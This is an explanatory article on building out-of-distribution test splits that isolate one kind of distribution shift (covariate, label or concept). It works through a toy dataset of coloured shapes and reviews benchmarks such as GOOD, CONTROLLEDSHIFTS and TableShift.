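# Designing out-of-distribution data splits that isolate one kind of shift

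## Kinds of distribution shift and why a test should isolate one

A supervised machine-learning model learns from examples that each pair an input X (such as an image or a row of census data) with a label Y, the answer the model should give. To test the model on examples it did not learn from, developers divide the dataset into a training part, a validation part for tuning the model's settings, and a test part. This division is called a *split*. A test is *in-distribution* (ID) if its examples come from the same probability distribution as the training examples, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if they come from a different one. Any difference between the two distributions is a *distribution shift*.

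OOD tests exist because a model can score well for the wrong reason. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe a well-known case in which an image classifier saw most of its cows on green pasture and most of its camels in the desert. It associated pasture with cows, then failed on cows at the beach. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out that the label "OOD" doesn't specify which part of the setting changed. This problem extends well beyond reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and reward).

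Suppose a model learns to sort images into circles and squares from large red and green shapes. It scores 90% on held-out images of the same kind, but 60% on a new test set of much smaller, blue shapes. The 30-point drop could come from the colour, the size, or the combination, since a model might cope with small red shapes and large blue ones but still fail on small blue ones. The 60% score alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes. Testing the model separately on large blue shapes and on small red and green shapes would help. If it scored 89% on the large blue shapes and 62% on the small red and green ones, size would be the main cause.

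The right fix for a drop in accuracy depends on its cause. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so people who looked alike in the data had different chances of employment in the two states. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

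In another of their experiments, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and the model scored 69% on the general population. Giving more weight to the older people already in the data was enough to raise accuracy to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the model scored 66%. There were no older people to reweight, but new data from all ages raised accuracy to 73%. The three models had similar accuracy on the target population but needed different remedies.

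### The joint distribution and its parts

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label. It factorises in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(X) describes which inputs turn up, and P(Y|X) the probability of each label once the input is known. P(Y) gives the label frequencies, and P(X|Y) describes what the inputs of each class look like. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, note that the first form suits problems where the input causes the label, and the second suits problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. The usual names for shifts depend on which of these pieces move:

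- In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night.
- In *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, produce it by resampling handwritten digits until about 34% of them are zeros. Each zero looks as it did before.
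- In *concept shift*, P(Y|X) changes. Documents that once counted as relevant to a user's search no longer do, though not a word in them is different.

These definitions overlap because each one fixes some of the four pieces and leaves the others free to change. Suppose 80% of flu patients have a fever and 20% of other patients do. If one patient in ten has flu, a feverish patient has flu with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If half the patients have flu, that probability is 80%. This is label shift because the fever rates among patients with and without flu stay the same, but P(Y|X) still changes substantially.

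When the classes do not overlap at all, by contrast, a change in label frequencies counts as both label shift and covariate shift, because P(Y|X) does not change. A picture of a square is a square however common squares become. González and colleagues noticed this and separated the types by requiring P(X|Y) to change in covariate shift and both conditional distributions to change in concept shift.

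### A toy dataset

The examples below use an artificial dataset of 12,000 images, each showing one circle or one square and labelled by shape. The shapes are red, green or blue, with 2,000 images for each of the six combinations of shape and colour. Size, position and background vary at random, independently of shape and colour. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar dataset, with three shapes as labels and object colour, background colour and size as other attributes.

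Shape is an *invariant feature* here because its relation to the label is the same in any training or test set selected from these images. Colour is an *irrelevant feature*. Half the images of each colour are circles, so colour alone doesn't help predict the label. If a designer uses colour to create a shift, it becomes the *domain feature* of the split.

Selection alone can make an irrelevant feature predictive. Divide the 12,000 images like this:

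| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training circles | 1,800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Training squares | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Test circles | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Test squares | 1,800 | 200 | 1,000 |

In the training part 90% of red images are circles, and in the test part 10% are. A correlation that holds in training but fails in the test is a *spurious correlation*. A model that used only colour, answering "circle" for red and "square" for green and guessing on blue, would get about 77% right on the training images and 23% on the test images. A model that used shape would get everything right on both. Dividing the same 12,000 images at random gives the control condition, a *no-shift split*, in which the colour-only model would get about 50% right on both parts.

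The usual baseline in this field is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which is ordinary training that minimises the average error over the pooled training data. In this split, ERM leads a model to rely on shape only to the extent that the 200 red squares, the 200 green circles and the blue images make colour a worse predictor.

Many competing methods also need training data divided into labelled groups, or *environments*, each with its own distribution. The training images above could form two environments of equal size, with circles making up 95% of the red images in one and 85% in the other. The link between colour and label then varies across environments while the link between shape and label does not, and a method can use this difference. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the best-known of these methods, tries to find a representation of the input for which the same classifier is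 optimal in every environment.

### Two meanings of "concept shift"

The split above is a covariate shift by the definitions, because red squares occur at different rates in the two parts, which changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). X is the whole image, including the shape, so a red square has the label "square" in both parts. The probability of the label given the colour alone, P(Y|colour), does change, and this can be mistaken for a change in P(Y|X).

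Many benchmark papers call it concept shift anyway. In *GOOD*, a benchmark of graph datasets, Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed. They then build it by changing correlations with an irrelevant feature, and acknowledge that P(X) inevitably changes too.

Concept shift in the strict sense needs a new labelling rule. Suppose the people who label the test images keep the same images but decide that red squares now count as circles. A model that learned the old rule perfectly will get every red square wrong, and no training method could have prevented this without some hint that the rule would change. In the colour-correlation split, a model that learned the shape rule still scores 100%, so failure there is evidence against the model in a way that failure under a new labelling rule mostly isn't. Either kind of split may be reported as "concept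 shift", so readers need to know which one was used to interpret the result.

There is an awkward case in between. Flip the labels of a quarter of the images at random, so that shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Then paint the shapes according to the flipped labels: in training, 90% of images labelled "circle" are red and the rest green, with the proportions swapped for "square". In the test, reverse the colours. Now take a picture of a red circle. In training its label is "circle" with probability

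(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) ≈ 0.96

and in the test with probability

(0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.25

This time both P(Y|X) and P(X) have changed. Colour carries information about the label that shape does not, because the colour follows the flipped label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls the invariant features in such data "partially informative". It calls them "fully informative" when they contain all the information the input has about the label, as in the unflipped toy images.

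This distinction has changed the outcome of experiments. The original Colored MNIST, a popular test set of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with the label, belongs to the partially informative kind. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues built a variant in which selection alone produces the correlation, leaving P(Y|X) unchanged. IRM did much better than ERM on the original, but neither method clearly won on the variant. Both datasets could be labelled "colour correlation", yet they would support opposite conclusions about whether IRM is worth using.

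A different vocabulary avoids the ambiguous term. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, assume that the labelling rule and the label frequencies stay fixed, and divide what remains into two kinds of shift. *Diversity shift* comes from feature values that occur in only one of the two parts, such as blue shapes in the test and none in training. *Correlation shift* comes from values that occur in both parts but with a different relation to the label, such as red in the table of counts above. (They also give formulas for the amount of each.)

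*Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) defines correlation shift more strictly: the label frequencies stay fixed, the inputs look the same for any given combination of label and irrelevant attribute, and only the frequency of the attribute within each label changes. The toy split meets all three conditions. Each part has 3,000 circles and 3,000 squares, red circles look alike in both parts, and only the share of circles that are red differs.

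The names have not settled. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2025) pairs "correlation shift" with "covariate shift", and by the second it means new feature values in the test set, roughly Ye's diversity shift. Jeon and colleagues say "unseen data shift" for that, and add "low data drift" for values that are rare in training and common in the test. In terms of the toy images, the main names line up like this:

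| Change between training and test | Type by the formal definitions | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green shapes in training, blue in the test | Covariate shift | Diversity shift, unseen data shift |
| Red goes with circles in training and with squares in the test | Covariate shift, as long as shape settles the label | Correlation shift, spurious correlation, "concept shift" in the loose sense |
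| Red squares get the label "circle" in the test | Concept shift | "Concept shift" in the strict sense |
| Circles go from 50% to 80% of the images | Label shift, and also covariate shift, since shape settles the label | Prior probability shift |

The first row's claim that P(Y|X) "stays the same" is an assumption if the training data have no blue shapes, because those data do not determine P(Y|X) for a blue circle. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that where test inputs fall outside the range of the training inputs, the usual measure of concept shift can take arbitrary values and cannot be estimated from any sample. The assumption is safe for coloured circles, because the designer knows the labelling rule, but it needs justification for scans from a hospital that contributed no training data.

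### What isolation gains and what it gives up

When a test changes only one thing, any drop in performance has a known cause, at least when measured against a no-shift split of the same data. Such a test also allows a fairer comparison of methods. Ye and colleagues compared ERM with a range of algorithms designed for OOD data, using one group of datasets dominated by diversity shift and another dominated by correlation shift. Most of the algorithms beat ERM on at most one of the two groups, which an average over both would have hidden. González and colleagues found that many methods for estimating class frequencies are robust to label shift but not to other kinds of shift. In reinforcement learning, Wibowo and colleagues report that the ranking of methods depends on which component of the task has changed.

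Isolating one shift makes a test less like deployment, where shifts tend to occur together. In iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs, the test images come from cameras absent from the training data, and the number of images per species is also uneven. Jeon and colleagues tested 26 methods on single and combined shifts and found that combinations usually lowered accuracy more. But adding another shift to spurious correlation, the hardest single shift, barely lowered accuracy further, so the drops from two isolated tests can't simply be added to predict how much accuracy a model will lose when both shifts occur at once.

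## Choosing the feature to shift

Colour was a safe domain feature in the toy dataset because every colour has as many circles as squares. Real datasets offer no such guarantee, and a feature that looks irrelevant may still be correlated with the label. A designer can vet the candidates in five steps:

1. List the features whose values might differ between training and use, including those that exist only as metadata, such as a date or a hospital.
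2. Consider whether each feature could help determine the label. If changing it alone could change the correct answer, it is a poor choice.
3. Measure its association with the label in the data.
4. Check which other features change along with it.
5. Divide its values into a small number of groups, so that whole groups can go into training or test.

The third step matters because splitting on a feature associated with the label also shifts the label frequencies. Suppose 10% of small molecules and 20% of large ones are active against a virus, and a designer trains on the small ones and tests on the large ones. P(Y|X) stays the same, because size is part of the input and selecting items by something in the input can't change the probability of a label given that input. But the share of active molecules doubles between training and test, so a drop in performance could come from the new sizes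 or from the new label frequencies.

Gui and colleagues sort input features into those that determine the label, those merely associated with it, and those independent of it. They aim to shift only independent features, which they choose from prior knowledge. They acknowledge that the three kinds may be hard to separate in practice, but argue that including some associated features won't affect their benchmark because the shifts are large. That may be good enough for ranking methods, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know what caused a drop in performance.

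### Size, scaffold, sentence length and year

One of the GOOD tasks is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication, and one of its domain features is the number of atoms. Gui and colleagues reason that size should not determine the label. *Improving generalisability of 3D binding affinity models in low data regimes* (2024) gives some reason to doubt this, because it reports that, in a related task, larger compounds generally bind more strongly to their targets. The study also includes a baseline model whose only input is molecular weight. A baseline like this is a good way to carry out the third step for any candidate feature. If a model given only that feature beats guessing on held-out data, the feature is not independent of the label. Such a model can also detect relationships that a correlation coefficient would miss, such as medium-sized molecules being the most active.

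*Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization* (2017) supports the same conclusion. Classifiers performed impressively with simple descriptions of molecules, mostly counts of different atoms, with no information about molecular shape. Neither study is about HIV, so the assumption in GOOD may still hold, but training a model on size alone would be an easy way to test it. Size also correlates with other properties. In a dataset for dopamine drug discovery, *Discrimination vs. Generation* (2024) found that molecular weight had a correlation of 0.9 with atom count and 0.4 with lipophilicity, the tendency to dissolve in fats. A split by size in such data would probably shift lipophilicity too.

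The other molecular feature in GOOD is the *scaffold*, the two-dimensional framework that remains after removing a molecule's side chains. Independence is less plausible here, because the scaffold is a large part of the structure that determines whether a molecule fits its target. Chemists also tend to make many variants of a promising scaffold, so the share of active molecules may differ a lot between scaffolds. Many scaffolds will occur only once or twice in a dataset, which makes the share for each one too noisy to use. It is better to compare the shares across the groups that will go into training and test.

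In a task of classifying sentences as positive or negative, Gui and colleagues shift sentence length, reasoning that length should not affect sentiment. Although this is plausible for language in general, length will predict the label in a dataset where unhappy reviewers write longer sentences. Even with perfectly balanced labels, a longer sentence has more room for a negation or a "but" that reverses its meaning. A model that fails on long sentences may be failing on those constructions, so it would help to compare long and short sentences that contain no negation.

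Publication year is the weakest of the four candidates because the mix of subject areas changes with it. The task is to assign computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv to one of 40 subject areas, using their citation network. *Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift* (2024) uses a subset of this network with six subject areas. The share of papers on artificial intelligence falls notably between its source and target data, while the shares for computer vision and machine learning grow. Systems and control has no papers until 2007.

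Unlike the other candidates, year isn't part of the input, which consists of a 128-number vector for each paper and the citation links. Selecting by year can therefore change P(Y|X). If earlier papers on control theory were labeled with other subject areas, the same kind of paper has different labels in different years, which is concept shift in the strict sense. Selecting by hospital, country or other metadata carries the same risk.

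*Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), which introduced the dataset, reports that a standard graph neural network reached 73.54% accuracy on a random split and did worse on a split by date. Several changes could explain the difference. *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (2022) mentions the changing popularity of research topics, and *Rethinking Graph Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) notes that the features, links and labels of citation networks all depend strongly on time. A split by date is therefore a poor way to isolate one shift, although it is a realistic test of a system that will classify next year's papers.

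If a feature has many values, they need to be grouped. Gui and colleagues put molecules of similar size into one environment, partly to keep training time down. Scaffolds have no natural order, so the designer has to decide what makes two of them similar. Each group should contain enough examples of every label, and the training set needs at least two groups if any method being tested learns from differences between environments.

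### How much control the data allow

How far a designer can guarantee independence depends on where the data come from. In synthetic data, the designer generates each item. For GOOD-Motif, Gui and colleagues join a base graph, such as a wheel or ladder, to a small motif, such as a house or cycle. Only the motif determines the label, so they can vary the base graph's type or size without changing the label.

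*Semi-artificial* data consist of real items with an added feature. GOOD-CMNIST turns handwritten digits into graphs and colours them, with five colours for training, a sixth for validation and a seventh for testing. The designer controls the colour completely, though not the handwriting. Gui and colleagues add features because it is hard to change the structure of a real graph without losing its meaning.

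With real data, the designer can only select examples, as in an observational study. Selecting large molecules, for instance, also selects the other properties that large molecules tend to have. Colouring digits at random is more like a randomised trial, because it breaks any link between colour and everything else about a digit.

Careful selection can fix some of this. In the example above, suppose the test part has 1,000 large molecules, of which 200 are active. Dropping 111 of the active ones would lower the active share to the 10% found in training. Selecting by label like this is safe only if the input determines the label. Otherwise it changes P(Y|X), as in the flu example. A designer could match lipophilicity between the two parts in the same way, but matching each extra property means discarding more data.

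### Separating the axis from the cut

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) gives a general recipe for selecting from real data. A *characterisation function* c gives each item s a value or description, e = c(s), which sets the axis along which the data will shift. A *splitting function* f then uses e to assign the item to the "seen" part, for training and validation, or the "unseen" part, for testing. In the toy dataset, c could measure the area of each shape and f could hold out the largest 15%. The designer can change either function without changing the other.

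They apply the recipe to about 45,000 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The task is to predict the path of a vehicle, the *ego-agent*, from its recent movement, the map and the movements of other road users. They build three benchmarks:

- BackgroundAgents counts the road users that human annotators judged irrelevant to the ego-agent's behaviour, and holds out the 15% of scenes with the most.
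- EgoSafeShift scores how safety-critical each scene is for the ego-agent, and holds out the top 15%.
- Environments turns each road map into a graph, clusters similar graphs, and holds out the most distinct clusters.

A uniform random split of the same scenes is the no-shift control. The table shows the average change from validation to test across five models. Final-position error is the distance between the vehicle's true end point and the closest of six predictions. The miss rate is the share of scenes where no prediction comes close enough to the true path. The collision rate is the share of scenes where a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's true path.

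| Split | Final-position error | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +0.6% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | +26.3% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +2.0% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +13.0% | +8.5% | −5.4% |

The uniform row shows that the other changes come mostly from how the scenes were divided. Navarro and colleagues also claim that re-splitting one dataset makes the induced shift "the only variation". Re-splitting does keep the format and quality of the recordings the same, but other features can still vary with the one used to make the split. Their example of a held-out environment is a fast, straight road with few crossings, so speed and the amount of interaction between vehicles probably shift along with the road layout.

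The axes behind BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift seem to be negatively related, in that scenes crowded with irrelevant road users are rarely the most safety-critical ones. The two test sets share only 1% of their scenes (as a share of all the scenes in either), or roughly 130 scenes. Two unrelated selections of 15% would share about 8%, or about 1,000 scenes, since 0.15 × 0.15 / (0.30 − 0.0225) ≈ 0.08. Navarro and colleagues take the 1% overlap as a sign that the benchmarks test separate conditions, and they report an overlap of about 8% between the uniform test set and each of the others, as expected by chance.

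### What a falling collision rate means

BackgroundAgents makes a second change that complicates its results. After selecting crowded scenes for the test set, Navarro and colleagues mask the irrelevant road users in them but leave the training scenes unchanged. A good model should predict the same path with or without these road users, but masking them means that the models are never tested on the crowds that define the test set.

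One of the five models receives only the ego-agent's own past movement, so masking other road users can't affect its predictions. Its final-position error still rose by 12.3%, which suggests that the selected scenes are themselves harder to predict. The errors of the other four models rose by 21% to 27%. Some of the extra increase may come from masking, but their errors might have risen more than the first model's on these scenes even without masking.

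The collision rate of the movement-only model fell by 12.5%, although nothing in its input showed that road users were missing. Navarro and colleagues describe the test collisions as collisions with the remaining, relevant road users. If collisions with masked road users aren't counted, there are fewer road users to hit. The small overlap with EgoSafeShift suggests that the selected scenes may also be less dangerous. Either would lower the collision rate without any improvement in the predictions, so the fall of 21.9% isn't evidence that the models drive more safely around irrelevant road users.

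Testing the same crowded scenes with and without masking would isolate the effect of masking, as long as collisions were counted against the same road users both times. Comparing unmasked crowded scenes with unmasked ordinary ones would isolate the effect of selection. Repeated training runs would also help, because Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per benchmark, and one model's collision rate changed by 7% even under the uniform split.

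### Are clean splits possible with real data?

In *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) doubt that isolating shifts is worthwhile. They argue that pure covariate or concept shifts rarely happen in practice, and that GOOD's approach can be properly implemented only on synthetic datasets or on real ones with synthetic features added. When a real dataset has no synthetic features, the designer has to screen the existing ones, which limits the possible splits.

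Their alternative works on any graph and doesn't try to distinguish covariate from concept shift. They compute a structural property for every node, sort the nodes by it, and treat one half as in-distribution and the other as OOD. They use three properties:

- *Popularity* is a node's PageRank, the share of time that a random walker following links, with occasional jumps to a random node, would spend there. Training uses the popular nodes.
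- *Locality* is the same measure when the walker always jumps back to one chosen node. Training uses the region around that node.
- *Density* is the share of possible links between a node's neighbours that actually exist, c = 2γ / (d(d − 1)) for d neighbours with γ links among them. A node with four neighbours and three links among them has a density of 0.5. Training uses the dense nodes.

Across eight datasets, the accuracy of ERM fell by an average of 4.4% under the popularity shift, 13.6% under locality and 5.5% under density. These figures depend heavily on where the nodes are split. When Bazhenov and colleagues treated 90% of the nodes as in-distribution instead of half, the average drop under locality shrank to 1.0%, the smallest of the three, while the drop under density grew to 10.6%. At 90%, the in-distribution part covers nearly every region of the graph, whereas the remaining 10%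 are the most extreme nodes by density.

They also looked at class balance in three of the datasets. The popularity split barely changed it, the density split changed it more, and the locality split changed it most. This makes sense because linked nodes in these datasets tend to have the same label, so holding out a region can hold out much of a class. The 13.6% drop under locality therefore reflects both distance from the training region and a change in label frequencies, and the average alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

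This mixing is also the best reason to keep trying to build controlled splits. A diagnostic test can be informative without resembling deployment, where pure shifts may be rare. Gui and colleagues tested DIR, a method that tries to find the part of a graph that causes the label, on the HIV task. When they changed the correlation between molecule size and the label, DIR scored 72.6 and ERM scored 63.3, on a scale where guessing scores 50. When they tested on new sizes instead, DIR scored 57.1 and ERM scored 59.9. A single split that mixed the two changes could have hidden this reversal.

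A stronger, practical objection is that splitting real data on one feature can also shift others. GOOD's two domain features for the arXiv network are year and number of links. Bazhenov and colleagues find that splitting this network by date also shifts PageRank, since older papers have had more time to collect citations. Nodes with more links tend to have higher PageRank, so year and number of links are likely to shift together. But some splits mix shifts less than others. A popularity split that leaves class balance almost unchanged is much closer to a clean covariate shift than a locality split is, and a designer can check this before training any model.

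### Choosing a split by its performance gap

A designer might also be tempted to try several splits and keep one on which models do poorly. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) did this openly in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Their benchmark has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on real tabular data, and they included only tasks on which well-tuned standard models did significantly worse, or at least differently, out of distribution.

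Where a realistic split was already known, they kept it if the gap in accuracy was at least one percentage point. Otherwise they chose a plausible variable from the literature, held out each of its values in turn, and kept the value or values with the largest gap. To predict whether diabetic patients will soon return to hospital, they tried several of the 21 admission sources and chose the emergency room, which gave a gap of 5.9 points. To predict sepsis, they split by length of stay, which gave a gap of 6.1 points, because a split between hospitals produced no gap.

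Leaving out shifts that cause no performance gap is reasonable in a benchmark for comparing methods, because you can't tell which method handles a shift best if the shift harms none of the models. But it means TableShift can't be used to estimate how often shifts harm tabular models. A reader who saw only the final list of tasks would also miss useful results, such as a sepsis model that transferred between two hospitals without a gap.

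Picking the split with the largest of many estimated gaps also tends to overstate its true gap. Suppose 21 possible splits all have a true gap of 2 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The largest estimate would be nearly 4 points on average. Choosing the split on one sample and measuring its gap on another avoids this bias. Noise matters less for the hospital task, where the standard error is 0.2 points, but even a precise estimate of the gap for the worst of many admission sources is a poor guide to the gap for a typical source.

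Selecting for large gaps can also make it harder to isolate one kind of shift. Gardner and colleagues found that larger gaps tended to go with larger changes in label frequencies (a correlation of about 0.7), so a search for the largest gap will tend to select splits in which label frequencies change along with the chosen feature. For example, in the public health insurance task, where the test set consists of people with disabilities, the share of people with coverage differs between training and test by about 41 percentage points.

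Some conclusions hold despite this kind of selection. Gardner and colleagues looked for splits on which tree-based models did badly, which if anything put those models at a disadvantage. Even so, no other method consistently beat them, so the selection can't explain that result. For claims about the size or cause of a gap, it is safer to choose the feature and the held-out values before training any model, and to report every split tried, including those without a gap.

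## Building covariate, concept and no-shift splits from one dataset

A designer can build several kinds of test from one domain feature. In the toy dataset, the designer can use colour alone to build a test on a new colour, a test that pairs each colour with the opposite label, and a control with no shift. Building all three from the same data helps because separate datasets differ in many ways besides their shifts. For example, Ye and colleagues classified each of their datasets as having either diversity shift or correlation shift. A method that does better on their correlation-shift datasets may be good at handling that shift, or it may just suit those images.

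Gui and colleagues designed GOOD to remove this ambiguity. They built covariate, concept and no-shift splits for each of 17 pairs of dataset and domain feature, for a total of 51 splits across 11 datasets. They knew of no earlier benchmark that offered both shifts for the same feature, and *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) still describes GOOD as the first. GOOD's concept splits use concept shift in the loose sense, meaning that the correlation between the domain feature and the label changes.

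### How GOOD divides a dataset

For a covariate split of real data, Gui and colleagues sort the items by the domain feature and cut the sorted list into domains, for example five domains with 20% of the items each. They then assign each whole domain to training, validation or test, without using the labels at any step.

The cuts can leave a wide gap between training and test sizes. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) reports training sentences of 1 to 7 words and test sentences of 15 to 56 words in the sentiment task, and training molecules of 17 to 222 atoms in the HIV task. The held-out HIV molecules are therefore the small ones. "Size shift" can thus mean larger test items in one dataset and smaller test items in another, and a method that handles one direction may not handle the other.

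A concept split has to take the label into account as well. In the terms of Navarro and colleagues, the splitting function needs both the value of the domain feature and the label. For real data, the procedure is:

1. Decide how strongly each domain should go with each label in each part of the split.
2. Turn these targets into a probability of inclusion for every combination of domain and label.
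3. Scan the dataset, including each item with its probability.
4. Remove the selected items and repeat the scan for the next part.
5. Put everything that remains into the last part.

Some tasks have many labels (one citation network has 70 classes) or a numerical label. Setting a probability for every combination would then be impractical, so Gui and colleagues first group the labels into "high" and "low".

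GOOD puts every remaining example in the last part, so that part's size and the strength of its correlation depend on what the earlier scans took. The parts of its HIV dataset add up to 41,127 molecules in every split. Suppose a designer starts with 2,000 red circles and 2,000 red squares and wants 90% of the red training images to be circles. Including each red circle with probability 0.72 and each red square with probability 0.08 gives about 1,440 circles and 160 squares. That leaves about 560 circles and 1,840 squares. If all of them go into the test part, about 23% of its red images are circles. To reach 10%, the designer would have to throw away about 356 of the circles.

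The control is a random split, with about 60% of the items for training and 20% each for validation and testing.

### Five subsets

In the covariate and concept splits, Gui and colleagues shuffle the training data and set some of it aside as an ID validation set and an ID test set. Together with the remaining training data and the OOD validation and test sets, this makes five subsets. The ID test set measures how well a model performs without the shift, so a tester can compute the gap between ID and OOD performance from a single trained model.

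In a concept split, the ID test set contains the same spurious correlation as the training set, which raises the score of any model that exploits it. On the HIV task with size as the domain feature, ERM scored 88.1 on the concept split's ID test set but 80.9 in the no-shift split. Gui and colleagues attribute the generally lower no-shift scores to more varied training data. That may be part of the reason, but the spurious correlation in the concept split probably contributes too.

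The two validation sets lead to different choices of model. In the same concept split, ERM scored 44.8 on the OOD test set when training was stopped based on ID validation, and 63.3 when it was stopped based on OOD validation. Guessing scores 50, so the first model was probably relying on a correlation that was reversed in the test set. Getting the higher score requires some shifted data to tune on, which many developers won't have.

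The subset names in the GOOD software can be misleading. The documentation lists them as `train`, `id_val`, `id_test`, `val` and `test`, but the two `id_` names don't apply to the no-shift split. `test` is therefore an OOD test set in the covariate and concept splits and an ordinary ID test set in the no-shift split.

### GOOD-Motif

Because GOOD-Motif is synthetic, Gui and colleagues can set the correlations between base and motif directly. The dataset has 30,000 graphs and three motifs: a house, a cycle and a crane. They adapted it from an earlier dataset, Spurious-Motif, which combined a correlation between base and label with a change in graph size. A model could have failed on Spurious-Motif because of either one.

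In the covariate split by base, the training graphs have a wheel, a tree or a ladder as their base. The validation graphs have a star and the test graphs have a path.

The concept split uses only wheels, trees and ladders as bases. In training, houses mostly go with wheels, cycles with trees and cranes with ladders. This pairing holds for 99%, 97% and 95% of the graphs in the three training environments. It is weak in the validation set and absent from the test set. If the environments are equally large, about 380 of the 12,600 training graphs break the pairing. A model that used only the base would classify about 97% of the training graphs correctly, but only a third of the test graphs.

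The three rates differ so that a method can learn that the pairing is unreliable. They are close together because mixing very different correlations would weaken the overall correlation, which would reduce the shift between training and test.

GOOD-Motif also has splits by size, in which bases and motifs are paired at random. In the covariate version, the training graphs have 6 to 45 nodes, the OOD validation graphs 20 to 75 and the test graphs 68 to 155. The training and validation ranges overlap, but every test graph is larger than every training graph, so the shift from training to validation is much milder than the shift from training to test.

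### The toy splits at equal sizes

A designer can put 3,200 toy images in every training set and 1,600 in every test set. In the table, colour agrees with the label when a circle is red or a square is green.

| Set | Red circles | Red squares | Green circles | Green squares | Blue circles | Blue squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlated training | 1,440 | 160 | 160 | 1,440 | 0 | 0 |
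| No-shift test | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariate test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Concept test | 80 | 720 | 720 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The no-shift and covariate tests use the same model, trained on the balanced set, so the no-shift result is the control for the covariate result. The concept test uses a second model, trained on the correlated set. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of that model's training images and 10% of its test images.

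Half of the images in the correlated training set are red, and half are circles. The same is true of the concept test. A designer who checked only the colour frequencies and the label frequencies would find no difference between them. What changes is how colours and shapes combine:

| | Share of correlated training set | Share of concept test |
|---|---|---|
| Red circles | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Red squares | 0.05 | 0.45 |
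| Green circles | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Green squares | 0.45 | 0.05 |

It is worth running both models on both red-and-green tests. If the second model uses only colour, it will score 50% on the no-shift test and 10% on the concept test. The first model had no correlation to learn, so it should do about equally well on both. If the first model does worse on the concept test, red squares and green circles are probably harder to recognise, and the correlation isn't the only cause of the second model's errors.

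Too few examples is another possible cause, because the second model saw only 160 red squares and 160 green circles. Training a third model on 160 images of each shape in red and 160 of each in green would show whether that is enough when colour doesn't help predict the label.

### Why selection changes P(X) as well

The concept test changes P(X), because red squares rise from 5% of the images to 45%. Gui and colleagues consider some change in P(X) inevitable. When the domain feature is correlated with the label, it is also correlated with the invariant feature that determines the label, so the mix of inputs changes. A short derivation shows when this is true.

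Let c be the colour of image x. If the designer selects by colour and label alone, all images with the same colour and label become more or less common by the same factor r(c, y) between training and test:

P_test(x, y) = r(c, y) · P_train(x, y)

Adding up over the labels gives the new distribution of inputs:

P_test(x) = P_train(x) · Σ_y r(c, y) · P_train(y|x)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the new labelling probabilities:

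P_test(y|x) = r(c, y) · P_train(y|x) / Σ_y′ r(c, y′) · P_train(y′|x)

Suppose first that shape fixes the label. Then P_train(y|x) is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other, so the factors r cancel in the last line and P(Y|X) does not change. Only P(X) and P(Y|colour) change, so the shift is entirely covariate.

Now suppose that the label matches the shape only 75% of the time, and that shape and colour are independent given the label. In this flipped-label case from earlier, the probability that a round red shape has the label "circle" falls from 0.96 to 0.25. P(Y|X) changes, but P(X) does too, because round red shapes fall from 35% of the images to 15% and square red shapes rise from 15% to 35%.

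A different choice of r can't keep P(X) fixed either. That would require the sum in the second line to equal 1 for every image. For a red image whose label is "circle" with probability p, this means

r(red, circle) · p + r(red, square) · (1 − p) = 1

In the training data, p is 0.96 for red round shapes and 0.75 for red squares. The equation can hold for both values only if both factors are 1, which means there is no shift among the red images. The same is true of the green images. Selecting by colour and label therefore can't produce a pure concept shift if something besides colour helps to predict the label. If nothing else did, there would be no invariant feature for the model to find.
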